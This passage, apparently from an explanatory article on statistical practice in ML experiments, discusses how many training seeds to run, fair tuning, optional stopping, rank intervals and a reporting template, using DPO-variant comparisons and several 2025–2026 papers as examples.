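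Each pair needs its own seed. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), which used a language model to search for solutions to 120 tasks, repeated one search four times from the same starting samples. The number of tasks solved had a standard deviation of 0.19 across those repeats, but 2.24 across three different draws of starting samples. An error bar based on the repeats would have been more than ten times too small.

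### Equal tuning and extra runs for close contenders

Running more seeds can't correct for unequal tuning. A researcher who tries twenty settings for a new method and one for the old method gives the new one an advantage, and extra seeds only measure that advantage more precisely. A fair comparison gives each method the same number of trials over a similarly wide range of settings, then scores the chosen settings on new seeds.

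Li kept the default settings for the DPO variants partly to avoid the cost of tuning each one. At the prices in Li's budget, trying ten settings for each of the 20 variants would have cost about $340.

Extra runs are most useful for methods near the top of the ranking. But a researcher who keeps adding runs and stops at the first significant result will find too many false differences. With five equal batches and a test after each, two equally good methods will show a significant difference at some point about 14% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single test.

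A rule fixed in advance avoids this. For the DPO variants, the rule could be to run all 20 five times, then run plain DPO and the two best variants 15 more times each, and use only those new runs in the final test. With σ at 2.6 points, the test has 80% power to detect a 3-point lead over plain DPO for either variant. This takes 145 runs in total, while giving all 20 variants enough runs for the same power would take 460. However, a good variant can miss the final test through bad luck in its first five runs.

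### When a run is too expensive to repeat

For small models, cost is a weak reason to make only a few runs. Li's roughly 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours, or $705 at $3 an hour. At the same rates, running two DPO variants 107 times each at 1.5 billion parameters would cost about $360, and that is enough runs to detect a 1-point difference. At 7 billion parameters, one DPO run takes about six hours, so the same comparison would cost about $4,000 if σ were the same. Making 12 runs of each method would cost about $450.

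Safety experiments can be just as affordable. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studied how a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. It used five fine-tuning seeds per condition, and its roughly 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed took about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards. The five seeds shared one generated dataset for each trait, so the intervals don't include variation between datasets.

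The objection is much stronger for large models and for wide searches over settings, where running five seeds multiplies an already large bill by five. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeated seeds are uncommon in comparisons that train models from scratch at 1 to 8 billion parameters. It uses three seeds for nearly every setting up to 3.1 billion parameters, but few groups could run that many at the size of the leading models.

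One option is to repeat only part of the experiment. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), which studies how to divide a data budget between supervised and preference training, ran its full sweep without repeated seeds but used three seeds to check the stability of some results. In one set of experiments, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used three to five seeds for its smaller models and one to three for the larger ones. Repeating small-scale runs can show that a difference is real at that scale, but the difference may not hold at a larger one, as when SimPO changed rank at 7 billion parameters.

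Researchers can also estimate the standard deviation from runs that use less compute. If it is 2.6 points, one run has to beat another by more than 1.96 × √2 × 2.6, or 7.2 points, for the difference to be significant. *Straight to Zero* (2025), which compares learning rate schedules, repeated only its 111-million-parameter models, five times each. It found very little variation except at the highest learning rates, where training sometimes became unstable. If larger models become unstable more easily, a standard deviation estimated from small models would be too low for them.

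Borrowing a variance estimate from another task is even riskier. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the variance in accuracy between seeds was 18.22 on one task and 0.07 on another. The number of runs needed is proportional to the variance, so a plan based on the wrong task could be off by a factor of 260. When several borrowed estimates are plausible, the largest is the cautious choice.

The remaining option is to claim less. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) used one seed for most of its experiments on Bashkir. It states that its intervals cover only the test examples, and that it would need at least three seeds to confirm small differences such as 0.736 against 0.709. Stating these limits requires no extra runs and is much better than publishing an unqualified ranking, though three seeds might not be enough either.

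When a method is too expensive to run more than once, the sensible minimum is to repeat the methods on a smaller model, take a cautious standard deviation from those runs, and describe any lead below the resulting threshold as unresolved.

### Ranks, intervals, groups and separate runs

How a result is published determines how much of its uncertainty readers see. The table shows what they would learn about plain DPO in Li's comparison from each form of publication.

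| Form | Result for plain DPO | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 12th of 20 | Hides the gaps and the role of chance |
| Rank interval | 1st to 18th | Readers may take a wide interval as proof that methods are equal |
| Group of methods that could be best | Included, with 13 others | Doesn't order the methods outside the group |
| Funnel plot | Inside the 95% limits | Doesn't compare DPO with any particular variant |
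| All runs | Five separate scores | Readers have to do the analysis themselves |

Dividing a whole table into separate groups of indistinguishable methods doesn't work well. With a threshold of 6.0 points, ORPO can't be separated from DPO, 4.1 points lower, and DPO can't be separated from BetaDPO, another 4.0 points lower. But ORPO is 8.1 points above BetaDPO, which exceeds the threshold, so no set of separate groups can represent all three results. Reporting a single group of methods that could be the best avoids this problem and answers the question most readers have.

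Competition organizers have to pick a winner even when the scores don't show which entry is better. Pavão describes a wheat-detection contest in which 0.0001 points separated third place, which won a share of $15,000, from fourth, which won nothing. The organizers of an earlier contest on feature selection, which rewards models that need fewer inputs, handled close results better. They tested the difference between each pair of entries, counted unclear results as ties, and broke ties in favour of the entry that used clearly fewer inputs. A ranking of alignment methods could break ties by training cost or by loss of general ability.

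The most useful way to publish the result is probably a table sorted by average score, with a rank interval for each method and a mark beside every method that could be the best, along with a file of the scores from every run. A funnel plot is worth adding when the methods have different numbers of runs. The individual scores let others correct mistakes and investigate new questions. For example, readers couldn't calculate the correlations between DPO, KTO and SimPO from averages alone.

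Error bars also need a label that identifies the statistic. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) test a training-free safeguard for text diffusion models and state that the small number beside each score is the standard deviation over three generation seeds. On one set of prompts, the new safeguard allowed 29.4% unsafe outputs and its predecessor 32.4%, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.6 points. The difference is 2.2 standard errors, below the 2.8 required for significance in an unpaired test with three seeds per method. Readers can check this because the numbers are labeled; if they had been standard errors, the calculation would have been different and the evidence for a difference weaker.

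Formal rules seem to require less than this. In 2025, the checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked authors whether they reported error bars and which sources of variation these covered, but it set no minimum number of training runs. Even with the three seeds that *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends, a comparison can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 8 points when σ is 2.6, so requiring authors to state the smallest difference they could have detected would be more informative than requiring a fixed number of seeds.

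### A reporting template

A short report can contain everything a reader needs to judge a method's rank. The example uses IPO, one of the five methods that Li retrained with working seeds, and assumes the comparison with DPO was planned in advance.

| Item | Report for IPO |
|---|---|
| Settings | Learning rate 10⁻⁶, β = 0.1; no tuning for any method |
| Base model | Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 1.5 billion parameters |
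| Test | GSM8K, 1,319 problems, strict answer format, most likely token at each step |
| Runs | 3, with seeds 42, 123 and 456 |
| What the seed changed | Order of the training data |
| Excluded runs | Original runs with inactive seeds (52.39%) |
| Score of each run | 52.54%, 52.16%, 52.01% |
| Average and standard deviation | 52.24%, 0.27 points |
| Lead over DPO | 3.2 points (95% interval 0.5 to 5.8) |
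| Rank among five methods | 2nd (simultaneous 95% interval 1 to 4) |
| Smallest lead detectable with 80% power | 3.7 points |
| Variation not covered | Other base models, settings and test questions |

The last three calculated rows use the standard deviation pooled over all five methods, 1.46 points, because IPO's own standard deviation comes from only three runs. The interval for the lead excludes zero, but the rank interval still allows DPO to be better because it accounts for all ten comparisons between the five methods.

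The row for excluded runs should also list failed runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* reports that one of the three runs for one setting diverged and that the result for that setting comes from the other two. Without that note, readers would see a good average and not know that one run in three had failed.

A paper with one run per method can use the same template. It reports a standard deviation from another experiment and names that experiment, or leaves the rank interval blank if no suitable value exists.
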